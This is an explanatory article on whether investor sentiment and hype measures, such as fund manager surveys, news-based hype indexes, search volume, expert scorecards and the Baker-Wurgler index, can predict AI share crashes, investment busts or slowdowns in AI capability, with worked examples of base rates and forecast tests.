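# Can sentiment and hype measures predict AI investment busts or capability slowdowns?

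## What is being predicted, and what counts as a prediction

In finance, sentiment means how optimistic or pessimistic people are about an asset or a technology. Analysts measure it using surveys, the wording of news articles and online posts, and market behaviour such as trading volume. A hype measure is a number meant to show how far attention or enthusiasm exceeds what present results support. Analysts now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI), usually to try to predict whether and when the AI boom will falter.

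Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the main hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The question of warning signs became pressing that autumn, when AI shares fell sharply. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) reported on 25 November that the fall had briefly taken the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, 20% below its record close. Investors were selling because they doubted that AI could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the chips and data centres. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes this doubt as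 going "much deeper" than the troubles of any one company.

### Prices, spending and capability

People who expect the AI boom to end may mean any of three events. The first is a fall in the share prices of AI companies such as Nvidia or Alphabet. The second is an investment bust, meaning a fall in spending on AI, including venture funding (money invested in young private companies in return for a stake), borrowing, data centres and chips. The third is a capability slowdown, meaning a fall in the rate at which AI systems improve on a fixed measure. If the best system gained ten points on a test last year and four this year, progress has slowed even though the system is still getting better.

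Each of these can happen without the other two. On 29 October 2026, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13%, their worst trading day ever, after earnings and revenue came in below forecasts. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet had just spent $51.4 billion on capex in a single quarter. Yet the company left its capex plan for the year unchanged at $195 billion to $205 billion.

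Spending can also drop while share prices rise. Meta cut its capex from about $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023, and its shares nearly tripled over 2023. AI progress continued that spring, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was well ahead of its predecessors. In a much smaller case, the evening before Alphabet's fall, Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its shares rose about 4%.

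The clearest case of a capability slowdown without an investment bust comes from a neighbouring technology, computer processors. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, then hardly moved for a decade because faster chips ran too hot. Chip makers kept building factories, and chip shares did not crash until the general financial crisis of 2008. Other measures, such as the number of transistors on each chip, kept rising throughout. A claim that progress has slowed therefore needs to specify the measure.

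### The chain from mood to capability

The usual explanation for how investor or public mood could affect AI capability is that mood moves share prices, which determine how easily companies can raise money. On this account, companies use the money to buy compute (the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models), and compute drives capability.

Robert Shiller's *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014) describes news of price rises stirring enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person and amplifies stories that might justify the rise. In this account, prices rise first, and the enthusiasm that follows pushes them up further. A very optimistic sentiment reading may therefore only reflect a rise that has already happened, so a sentiment measure is useful for forecasting only if it predicts better than past prices alone.

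Share prices affect funding by changing the terms on which companies raise money. A company with a high share price can raise the same sum by issuing fewer new shares, and lenders feel safer with a borrower whom the market values highly. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that buys AI chips and rents out access to them, rose to a record as its shares fell 12%, though this does not show which moved the other. The link is weaker for a company that pays for data centres out of its own profits, but its spare cash can shrink too. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capex, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in one year.

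Funding turns into compute after a delay, because companies plan data centres years ahead. UBS analysts estimated in November 2026 that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028 at risk. The worry was partly political, since investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow building. Compute can therefore fall short for reasons that have little to do with sentiment. In the last step, developers turn compute into capability by training larger models and running more experiments, but they also find better methods, which can keep progress going for a time on the same hardware.

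A sentiment measure could be a decent guide to share prices and close to useless for capability, because each step between them may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a slump in sentiment lowers share prices half the time, and that each later step, from share prices to funding to compute to capability, also holds half the time. The slump would then reach funding in one case out of four, compute in one out of eight, and capability in one out of sixteen.

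The real links are unlikely to be so neat, and mood can also affect investment in other ways. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) points to one, in which people who distrust AI adopt it more slowly, which reduces revenue and weakens the case for investment, whatever traders feel. Mood might also predict an outcome without causing it. If engineers grow gloomy because they see experiments failing, their gloom could help forecast a slowdown it didn't cause. That is enough for forecasting, but it doesn't mean that cheering people up would prevent the slowdown. Evidence for one link isn't evidence for the next, so the following sections test each link separately.

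### What a prediction must state

"AI enthusiasm is out of hand and will end badly" is an opinion that no event can refute. To turn it into a prediction, its author has to name an event with a threshold, a time window, and a probability.

The Brookings commentary lists six plausible things to watch: investment levels, data-centre construction times, adoption, the price of AI products, competition between companies, and public trust. It gives no thresholds for concern, dates, or odds, so nobody could later check whether the indicators had worked. The commentary concedes that experts can rarely forecast bubbles before they burst. With invented numbers, a checkable version of one item might be that if public trust in AI falls below 30%, there is a 40% chance that the hyperscalers will spend less over the next four quarters than over the last four.

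*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017), a study of industry share prices since the 1920s, defines run-ups and crashes precisely enough that anyone with the same price records can identify the same ones. In its main test, a run-up is a price rise in which an industry's shares at least double within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. A crash is a fall of 40% or more within the following two years.

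Such a rule can miss large, slow declines. If an industry's shares lose 20% a year for four years after a run-up, they are down 36% after two years. That falls short of the threshold, so the rule records no crash, although investors have lost 59% by the end of the fourth year. Greenwood and colleagues knowingly accept such errors. They chose the short window so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and count the crash of 2000 as proof they were right.

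The probability should be compared with the base rate, which is how often the event happens regardless of any warning signal. Across all industries and months from 1926 to 2014, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a crash in any two-year period at 14%. If crashes followed a signal within two years 14% of the time, the signal would not help predict them.

Nobody has a base rate that good for AI investment busts or capability slowdowns. The American share-price study rests on 49,541 monthly observations of industries, though many overlap, so the number of independent cases is far smaller. The history of AI funding offers two AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply, chiefly in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s. Two cases can suggest a mechanism but are too few to establish how often such periods occur.

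Suppose a commentator announces every January for ten years that AI shares will fall 40% within twelve months, and in the eighth year they do. His warnings came true one time in ten, which is the base rate, the share of years in which a crash happened anyway. Listeners therefore learned nothing from them, even though he can truthfully say that he predicted the crash. The other nine warnings were false alarms, meaning that no crash followed within the stated period.

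Now suppose a second commentator warned in only two of those ten years, one of them the crash year. Half her warnings came true, which looks far better. But someone who picked two of the ten years at random would include the crash year one time in five, so luck could still explain her record.

Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, made this complaint about real forecasters in WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013). He said that after each crash the media single out somebody who predicted it, and nobody goes back over the earlier predictions to check whether the hit was luck. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller could call the next ten bubbles, and Shiller replied that he probably could if he lived long enough.

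Large bubbles are too rare for us to learn much from one person's forecasting record, so researchers apply a written rule to many past cases and count the false alarms. For example, American health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978. A crash warning at that point would have been wrong, because the shares rose by more than 65% a year on average for the next three years and did not fall significantly until 1981.

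Lead time, the time between a warning and the event, is another problem. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, but prices then doubled and fell only much later. Even a fixed rule gives uneven lead times. The doubling rule, applied to technology shares in the dot-com boom, would have given a warning in Germany in March 1998, 23 months before the peak, and in Switzerland at the peak. An investor who sold at once would have missed nearly two years of gains in Germany but sold at the peak in Switzerland. The earlier warning might be more useful to a regulator, or to a company about to sign a ten-year lease on a data centre.

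A rule can also fit the past by accident. If a researcher tries twenty worthless signals, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking good, on average one of them will. An out-of-sample test guards against this by trying the rule on data that its makers did not use to build it. Greenwood and colleagues built their rule on American industries, then tested it on industry sectors in other countries between 1985 and 2014. They acknowledge that this second set is not fully independent, because many countries had the same booms at about the same time. The problem is harder for AI hype measures built since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because they cover a single boom, which leaves very little fresh data to test them on.

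### Two meanings of "bubble"

Much of the argument about AI shares turns on the word "bubble", which people use in two quite different ways.

In the stricter sense, a bubble is a price above fundamental value, which is the worth today of all the cash an asset will pay its owners. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble component. Only P can be observed. Estimating F requires forecasting the cash and choosing a discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and bearing risk.

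Whether a price looks like a bubble can depend on small changes in the growth forecast. With a discount rate of 8%, a company that will pay out $10 billion next year is worth 10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $250 billion, if its payments grow 4% a year forever. At 5% growth it is worth $333 billion, and at 6%, $500 billion. A market price of $400 billion is then a large bubble, a modest one, or a bargain, depending on a percentage point or two of growth that nobody can observe yet. Fama calls the general difficulty the joint hypothesis problem. In Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he explains that a person cannot judge whether prices reflect the available information without a model of what the price should be, so when the price and the model disagree, either may be wrong.

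A technology can succeed even if shares in it were overpriced in this sense. Wang and Chen give the example of the dot-com bubble. Internet infrastructure, search and online shopping became central to the economy, although many internet companies of the late 1990s had been dramatically overvalued. Overpricing also doesn't require foolish optimism, because investors will knowingly hold an overpriced share if they expect the bubble component to grow as fast as the return they demand. If they demand 8% and see a one-in-five chance each year that the component vanishes, it has to grow 35% in every year that it survives (1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35). These investors may have no enthusiasm for the technology, so a survey of enthusiasm could miss them.

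In the other use, a bubble is a boom followed by a crash. Large historical studies use this definition because it requires no valuation model. Researchers set the size of the rise, the size of the fall and the window, then count the cases. But they can apply the label only after the fall, and Fama, in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, dismissed most bubbles as "twenty-twenty hindsight". Anyone who calls AI shares a bubble in this sense today is therefore making a forecast, which should include a threshold, a window and a probability. The count also doesn't show whether investors were carried away or reasoned well from good news until worse news came.

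Fama's Nobel lecture defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", which takes something from each use. Irrationality is hard to observe, for the reasons above, but researchers can check whether the decline was predictable by asking if anything visible during the rise separated the booms that crashed from the ones that continued.

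## How enthusiasm and pessimism about AI are measured

Surveys, news coverage, internet searches, expert ratings and market behaviour all reflect enthusiasm about AI, but they also respond to other factors. These measures are hard to interpret without knowing what those factors are.

### Surveys of investors

Every month, Bank of America asks professional investors about their holdings and expectations in its Global Fund Manager Survey. The May 2026 survey had 200 participants, who managed $517 billion in total, according to the bank's report *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026). Of these, 170 answered the global questions and 92 answered regional ones. Clients sign up through the bank and get the full results only for the months they take part in. The panel is therefore a changing group of volunteers, and a small monthly move in the results may only mean that different people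 replied.

The bank reports many answers as a "net" percentage, the share giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite one. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *For the first time in 20 years* that a net 20% of the fund managers in November 2025 thought companies were investing too much. That could mean 35% said too much and 15% too little, with half the panel undecided or content, or 58% said too much and 38% too little, with the panel sharply split.

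Some survey questions allow only one answer from a list. One asks for the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. The share choosing an AI bubble fell from 45% in November 2025 to 11% in May 2026, when 40% chose inflation, but some who switched may have feared a bubble as much as before. In the same May survey, the share who thought AI spending by the hyperscalers was the most likely source of a credit crisis doubled in a month, from 17% to 34%. An analyst could use the May survey to argue either that worry about AI was low or that it was rising fast.

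The bank's headline measure combines fund managers' expectations for global growth, the share of their funds they hold in cash, and how far they favour shares over other assets. The bank ranks these readings against their own history and scores the result on a scale that runs up to 10. None of the three is specific to AI. In April 2025 the measure fell steeply because of President Trump's tariffs. Jackson, in *April's BofA Fund Manager Survey 'the fifth most bearish in 25 years'*, described fund managers dumping American shares. Someone using the measure to track enthusiasm for AI would have recorded a collapse that had little to do with AI.

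The bank also treats average cash holdings of 4% or less as a signal to sell shares. Low cash means managers have already invested most of what they could. Hartnett and Shelekhin counted 24 such signals since 2011. The median result over the next four weeks was a fall of 1%, and outcomes ranged from a fall of 29% to a gain of 4%. The bank's gauges can also disagree, as they did in December 2025, when cash was at a record low of 3.3%. Rimmer noted in *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high* that the bank's Bull and Bear Indicator stood at 7.9, just short of the 8 that would have triggered its own sell signal.

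Fund managers may also invest in ways that don't match their beliefs. In November 2025, 53% of them thought AI shares were in a bubble, yet the headline measure of optimism was at its highest since February. A manager may expect a crash eventually but stay invested because clients leave funds that lag a rising market. A manager's answers about bubbles and holdings can therefore conflict even when both are honest.

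### News coverage and tone

Newspapers and news agencies publish every day, so text gives a far more frequent reading than a monthly survey. Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025), in *The Hype Index*, counted headlines about companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, over 326 trading days from December 2023 to April 2025. Their basic index is a stock's share of the news on a given day:

Hype Index = articles mentioning the stock ÷ articles mentioning any stock in the S&P 100

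Big companies naturally get more coverage, so the second version divides by size:

Capitalization-adjusted Hype Index = stock's share of the news ÷ stock's share of total market value

Suppose a chip company gets 12% of the news coverage and makes up 8% of the group's market value. Its adjusted index is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, so it gets 50% more coverage than its size would suggest. A value of 1 means coverage is proportional to size.

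When coverage is steady, this division makes the index show less hype as a stock's price soars and more after it collapses. If the company's share price doubles while everything else stays the same, its share of market value rises from 8% to about 15%, and its adjusted index drops to 0.81. If the price halves, the index jumps to 2.9. Something like this happened in August 2024, when the adjusted index for technology stocks rose sharply, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the market crash and a steep fall in Intel's share price.

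The adjustment also changes which industries look overhyped. Technology companies received about 19% of the coverage, nearly tied with financial companies for the most. After the adjustment, technology had the lowest score of the eleven sectors, at 0.52, and real estate had the highest, at 3.12. Cao and colleagues say the low score doesn't mean that technology is intrinsically under-hyped, and they recommend watching how each sector's index changes over time. The adjusted and unadjusted versions are both shares of a fixed total, so neither can show a rise in excitement that lifts coverage of every company equally.

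Cao and colleagues set out to link their index to returns and volatility (the size of price swings), but their evidence is mostly visual. In their charts, the adjusted index moves together with the VIX, a measure of the volatility that traders expect, calculated from option prices. The index also peaked or bottomed out in nearly every sector around 5 August 2024, when share prices plunged. Because these movements coincided with the market turmoil, they don't show that the index gives advance warning. The researchers conclude that departures from the index's normal level often precede big moves in price or volatility, but they acknowledge earlier in the paper that they did not directly compute how changes in the index relate to later market moves.

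One apparent success is Nvidia, which in November 2024 met the criterion for being overhyped from an earlier paper by Cao and Geman. By April 2025, its shares had fallen 42%, from $149.07 to $86.62. This is only one case, and the low came days after the tariff announcement that made the whole market fall.

Coverage volume doesn't measure tone, since an article about a fraud counts as much as an article about a breakthrough. A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Cao, Shao and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model trained on financial text to score each article from −1 (very pessimistic) to +1 (very optimistic). A stock's daily score is the weighted average of its article scores, so three equally weighted articles scoring 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 give 0.2. A daily score of zero can mean that no article expressed an opinion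 or that strongly positive and negative articles cancelled out.

The follow-up combines tone, the Hype Index and a mathematical model of accelerating prices into a "bubble score", then trains a neural network on it. The researchers generated the bubble labels from these same components, so the network learns to reproduce their definition of a bubble. Its agreement with the labels is therefore not evidence that the definition is right.

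Text measures can also count irrelevant articles. In earlier work, Cao and colleagues found that a search for "AMD" returned articles about both the chip maker and the Armenian dram.

### Search volume

Google Trends shows how often people search for a term. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the term by the total for that place and period, and sets the highest point in the chosen window to 100. Every other point is a percentage of that peak. If interest in "AI bubble" later reaches twice its old peak, the earlier score of 100 becomes 50. Two analysts who choose different windows can therefore get different numbers for the same week.

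It is harder to tell why people searched. Someone who types "ChatGPT" usually wants to open it, so those searches track use more than excitement. A search for "Nvidia" may come from a gamer who wants a graphics card. Finance researchers have therefore preferred ticker symbols, such as NVDA, which few people type unless they are interested in the shares. Even then, the searcher might be planning to buy or to sell, and a sudden fall in price also prompts searches.

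### Scorecards made by experts

Experts can weigh evidence that counts of articles or searches don't capture, such as whether anyone knows how a technology will make money. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* is the most careful attempt to do this. It covers 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, deliberately including technologies that never attracted speculation. Someone who studied only bubbles might find that they all had excited press coverage, without noticing that many technologies with no bubble had it too.

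They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about how companies will make money from the technology, and which ones will. In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether the profits in radio would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmission equipment.
- Pure plays, meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology and whose shares investors can buy.
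- Narratives that bring investors' beliefs into line. An event often sets them off, as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic did for aviation.
- Novice investors. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimated their numbers partly from how many households owned shares, and partly from how many months an average worker had to work to buy an average share.

The scorecard built on these conditions runs from 0 to 8, with a higher score meaning a greater risk of a bubble. The conditions can differ between places for the same technology, as they did for electric lighting. Charles Brush's arc lamps amazed crowds in Cleveland and London, but it was unclear in both cities how to make money from lighting. In Cleveland, a small circle of wealthy local businessmen held the shares and seldom traded them. In London, the stock exchange let small investors trade on two weeks' credit, and a bubble in electric lighting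 companies formed in the spring of 1882.

*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), a press release from the university where Goldfarb and Kirsch both work, describes their framework as a tool for predicting disaster. Goldfarb and Kirsch are more cautious in the book. They say the framework's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a bubble, and they devote part of a chapter to technologies that should have produced bubbles by their theory and didn't. They also tried the finished framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery, which is a kind of out-of-sample test. But anyone scoring the internet today knows what happened to internet shares, which can affect their judgement of how uncertain its prospects once looked.

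Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and call it a bubble if many novices were investing and identifiable narratives were circulating. These criteria overlap with two of their four conditions, so those two are partly true of bubbles by definition. A fairer test is whether the four conditions predict boom and bust episodes, which depend only on prices. A high score also doesn't show when a bust would happen, and a technology could keep a high score for many years.

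Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, built a dashboard that he updates as new figures arrive. Azhar, in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*, describes five gauges:

| Gauge | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI capex as a share of the economy |
| Industry strain | AI investment divided by AI revenue |
| Revenue momentum | How fast AI revenue is growing |
| Valuation heat | How high share prices are relative to earnings |
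| Funding quality | How safely companies are financing the boom |

Each gauge can be green, amber or red. In *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, Nolan (2025) treats zero or one red gauge as a boom, two as a reason for caution, and three or more as a bubble. Most of the gauges compare spending or prices with business results, so they come closer than the Hype Index to measuring excess enthusiasm and not just attention.

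The method still leaves a lot to judgement. By November 2025 the industry-strain gauge had turned red, partly because Azhar had switched from his forecast of 2025 revenue to actual revenue for the previous twelve months. In a fast-growing industry, that choice can decide the gauge's colour. With invented numbers, $360 billion of investment is six times a past year's revenue of $60 billion but only four times a forecast of $90 billion.

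Early in 2026 Azhar put the ratio at 4.7, down from 6.1 five months earlier, and no gauge was red. By his own account, the ratio peaked at just over 4 in the telecoms bubble. He was reassured because the AI ratio was falling, whereas it had risen in past bubbles. His argument is reasonable, but it means the ratio's direction matters as well as its level, and the rule for counting reds doesn't specify how to weight the two.

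Azhar reports that at least three gauges were red before the crash in every historical bubble he studied, including railways in 1872 and telecoms in 2000. He designed the gauges using the same history, which weakens this evidence. His record also covers only crashes, so it can't show how common false alarms are. He would need to know how often three gauges turned red in booms that continued, which is the comparison Goldfarb and Kirsch made.

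### The Gartner Hype Cycle

The best-known picture of technological enthusiasm is the Hype Cycle, a five-stage curve from Gartner, an American research and consulting company. A breakthrough triggers interest, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then drops into a "trough of disillusionment". After that, people work out what the technology is good for, and it reaches mainstream use. Gartner's analysts judge where each technology sits on the curve and estimate how many years it needs to reach the mainstream, but the curve does not show when expectations will fall.

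Most technologies don't follow the curve, even though it has the same shape for all of them. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and found only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, that had moved through the whole cycle roughly as expected. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without a slump, and of those that do slump, about six in ten never recover.

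Gartner had placed generative AI, which produces text and images, past its peak. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study by Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez that checked this against venture funding, new start-ups, visits to AI websites, Google searches and media coverage. These should have been falling if people were becoming disillusioned. Media attention went up and down, but overall interest kept growing. Website visits dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was partly because students were on holiday.

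This is good evidence that generative AI had not entered the trough when Gartner said it had. It doesn't rule out a later trough, since interest also grows before a peak. Nor does it show that expectations were reasonable, because venture funding and press coverage are themselves measures of enthusiasm and would also have grown in an overheated market.

### How traders and companies behave

Actions may be a better measure of sentiment than opinions, because they cost money. Managers have good reason to sell new shares when the price looks high, so analysts count the companies that go public and add up the money they raise. For instance, 127 aviation-related companies sold shares to the public after Lindbergh's flight in 1927. But firms also issue shares because they need cash. An AI company that is building data centres has to raise money whether its shares are expensive or cheap, and a company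 that can raise billions privately may not go public even during a frenzy.

Investors who are pessimistic about a company can sell its shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Short interest is the number of shares sold this way and not yet bought back, usually given as a percentage of the shares available for trading. If short sellers owe 30 million shares out of 600 million, short interest is 5%. Some short sellers have no negative view of the company. For example, a fund that owns a company's convertible bonds, which it can exchange for shares, often sells the shares short to protect itself against a fall in their price. Short interest may also drop when prices rise, because mounting losses force pessimists to buy the shares back.

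The cost of insuring a company's debt, which hit a record for CoreWeave in November 2026, comes from contracts called credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its lenders. Roughly:

yearly fee ÷ share of the debt lost in a default = implied yearly chance of default

If insuring $10 million of debt with a credit default swap costs $300,000 a year, the fee is 3%. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, the implied chance of default is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5% a year. Traders usually think the chance is lower, because sellers want extra payment for taking the risk. Demand for protection can also push up the fee without anyone becoming more pessimistic, for example when a bank has lent so much to one company that its own rules require it to insure part of the loan. A swap also covers only one borrower's debts, so a heavily indebted owner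 of data centres could go bankrupt while AI flourishes.

The widely used sentiment index of Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler includes only one of these market measures, share issuance, along with other signs such as the first-day gains of newly listed companies.

### Telling hype from information

A more serious weakness of all these measures is that enthusiasm rises when a technology improves, so a high reading may reflect good information rather than excess. If a company releases a much more capable AI system, newspapers will write about it, people will search for it, investors will buy the company's shares and fund managers will cut their cash holdings. The measures would move in much the same way if the system were disappointing but well advertised.

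It can be hard to tell hype from justified optimism, even long afterwards. In mid-1879, the National Bell Telephone Company tried to sell shares with a face value of $100 and got only $50 for them. Within months, after what one historian called "a mad rush for the stock", the last batch sold for $600 a share. In between, Bell had settled its legal dispute with Western Union, the telegraph company that had been its most dangerous competitor. Any measure of hype would have soared, though investors had just received excellent news. Goldfarb and Kirsch investigated and could not say whether investors were carried away or had correctly worked out that Bell would dominate the telephone business.

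The usual remedy is to remove what fundamentals can explain. A researcher collects figures on business conditions, such as revenue or economic growth, and estimates how the sentiment measure normally moves with them:

M = a + bF + e

Here M is the measure, F is the fundamentals, and a and b are numbers estimated from past data. The researcher treats e, the part of the measure that fundamentals don't explain, as excess sentiment. Suppose news coverage of AI has in the past risen 0.4% for every 1% rise in AI revenue. If revenue doubles and coverage grows 70%, the researcher attributes 40 percentage points of that growth to fundamentals and 30 to hype.

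The accuracy of that leftover as a measure of hype depends on which fundamentals the researcher includes. If journalists wrote more because a new system will bring in revenue two years from now, some of the 30 points are information that present revenue can't reflect. The leftover can also understate hype. If excited investors fund start-ups that spend the money on AI services, their enthusiasm raises AI revenue. Removing the effect of revenue would then remove some of the hype that the researcher wanted to find.

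The adjusted Hype Index has a version of this second problem because it divides by market value. In Wang and Chen's notation, price includes both fundamental value and any bubble component, so dividing by price removes part of the bubble along with the company's size. Azhar's industry-strain gauge avoids this by dividing by revenue, but in a young industry current revenue is a poor guide to future profits.

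Forecasts of future revenue don't solve the problem either, because enthusiasm affects them too. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that with enough uncertainty, somebody can find a story that justifies any price. In early 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, though the online toy shop had taken in $30 million the previous year. Its chief executive said that revenue was growing 40% a month. At that pace, monthly sales would be 57 times higher after a year, which would make the price seem fairly reasonable. The company shut down in March 2001.

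The remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because estimating a and b requires data from a normal period and most AI-specific data cover only the present boom. If coverage has been excessive throughout the boom, the calculation will treat that excess as normal and count only a further surge as hype.

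## What investor sentiment says about later stock returns

Economists have looked for the effects of sentiment on share prices since the 1980s, mostly in data on the whole American stock market. Most recent studies fit a rule to past data and then test it on data not used to fit it.

### The standard test

The rule is a predictive regression, which relates the return in one period to the sentiment reading just before it:

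rₜ₊₁ = a + b × Sₜ + eₜ₊₁

Here r is the return on shares, usually minus the interest on cash, S is the sentiment measure, and e is the part of the return that sentiment doesn't predict. The researcher estimates a and b from past data. S is usually scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. If monthly returns are in per cent and b is −0.5, a reading one standard deviation above average goes with a return half a percentage point lower in the next month. If enthusiasm pushes prices above fundamental value and they later come back down, b should be negative.

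For the out-of-sample test, the researcher imitates an investor who had to forecast without knowing the future:

1. Fit the regression to an opening stretch of data, such as the first 20 years.
2. Use the estimated a and b to forecast the next month's return.
3. Make a rival forecast, which is just the average return of all the months so far.
4. When the month is over, add it to the data and repeat until the record ends.

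The out-of-sample R-squared compares the two sets of forecasts:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² ÷ Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r̂ is the sentiment forecast, r̄ is the historical average return, and Σ sums over all the forecast months. The value is positive if the sentiment forecasts were closer to the actual returns than the historical average was, and negative if the average was closer.

Suppose the squared errors of the historical average add up to 2,400 over ten years, and the squared errors of the sentiment forecast add up to 2,376. The R² is 1 − 2,376 ÷ 2,400, or 1%, and the typical miss shrinks from 4.47 percentage points a month to 4.45. If shares beat cash by 0.5 points in an average month, the sentiment forecast will mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.95 points. If returns follow a bell curve around the forecast, the chance that shares do worse than cash next month is 42% when the forecast is at the high end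 of that range and 50% when it is at the low end. The chance that they trail cash by ten points or more is about 0.7% at the high end and 1.2% at the low end.

The same R² of 1% can be worth money to an investor who trades on the forecast every month for decades. An investor who adjusted their shareholding in proportion to the forecast would earn an average return over cash about 80% higher than one who kept a constant holding, with swings about a third larger. A forecast that is useful to a fund manager may therefore be almost useless as a crash warning.

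### The Baker and Wurgler index

The sentiment index that researchers use most combines six signs of enthusiasm. Baker and Wurgler (2007), in *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market*, list them as follows:

- Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange.
- The number of companies going public.
- The average first-day gain of newly listed shares.
- Shares as a proportion of all the shares and debt that companies issue.
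- The dividend premium, which is how much more highly investors value companies that pay dividends than companies that don't. It falls when investors are excited, because dividends appeal to people who want safety.
- The closed-end fund discount. Closed-end funds issue a fixed number of shares, which often trade for less than the fund's investments are worth. The gap tends to widen when small investors are gloomy.

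Baker and Wurgler first removed the part of each series that economic growth, employment and recessions could explain. The step made almost no difference to the result. They then chose weights that capture as much as possible of the movement the six series have in common:

Sentiment = 0.23 × volume + 0.24 × listings + 0.29 × first-day gains + 0.23 × share issues − 0.32 × dividend premium − 0.23 × fund discount

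Each of the index's six components is measured in standard deviations from its own average. If all six are one standard deviation in the direction of enthusiasm, the index is 1.54.

Baker and Wurgler expected sentiment to matter most for companies that are young, small, volatile or unprofitable, because such companies are hard to value and hard to bet against. Investors can defend almost any price for a firm with no earnings history and a wide range of possible futures, but not for an electricity company with steady dividends. Shares in the harder-to-value companies also cost more to trade and to sell short, and a sceptic who is right in the end may run out of money while the price is still rising.

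They sorted American shares into ten groups by how much their prices had swung over the previous year. When sentiment rose by one standard deviation in a month, the most volatile group gained over two percentage points more than the market's movement would explain, and the safest shares slipped slightly. But after high sentiment, the volatile shares earned less on average than the safe ones, and after low sentiment they earned more. The standard theory, in which riskier shares always offer higher expected returns, can't easily explain this. Baker and Wurgler had reported the same kind of reversal for very fast-growing and distressed companies in *Investor Sentiment and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2004). Zhou's review of the field, *Measuring Investor Sentiment* (2018), calls the evidence on hard-to-value shares ample.

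The results for the whole market look large but are less certain. These are the average monthly returns that Baker and Wurgler calculated for 1966 to 2005:

| Sentiment in the month before | Large companies count for more | All companies count equally |
|---|---|---|
| More than one standard deviation above average | −0.34% | −0.41% |
| More than one standard deviation below average | +1.18% | +2.75% |

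In the first column, that is a loss of about 4% a year after high sentiment and a gain of about 15% a year after low sentiment. The gap is wider in the second column because small companies react more. However, the high readings cluster in a few episodes, such as the late 1960s, the early 1980s and the dot-com years, and Baker and Wurgler describe the statistical significance as modest. They conclude that crashes tend to come in periods of high sentiment, but that their timing within those periods is "very hard to predict".

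The early 1970s were an exception. Sentiment was low by most accounts, yet investors paid extreme prices for the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large, stable and consistently profitable American companies. An index that tracks new listings and small investors' moods could easily miss a boom like that.

### Newspapers and surveys

Sentiment can also move prices over much shorter periods. *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) measured pessimism in a daily market column in *The Wall Street Journal*. Prices fell after high pessimism, then recovered within days. If the gloomy columns had contained real news about companies' value, prices would have stayed down, so the result is good evidence that mood can move prices. But the signal fades within a week, too quickly to help predict a bust.

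Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six surveys of investor expectations from 1963 to 2011, covering individual investors, finance chiefs, newsletter writers and consumers. The surveys mostly rose and fell together, and investors put more money into share funds when they were optimistic.

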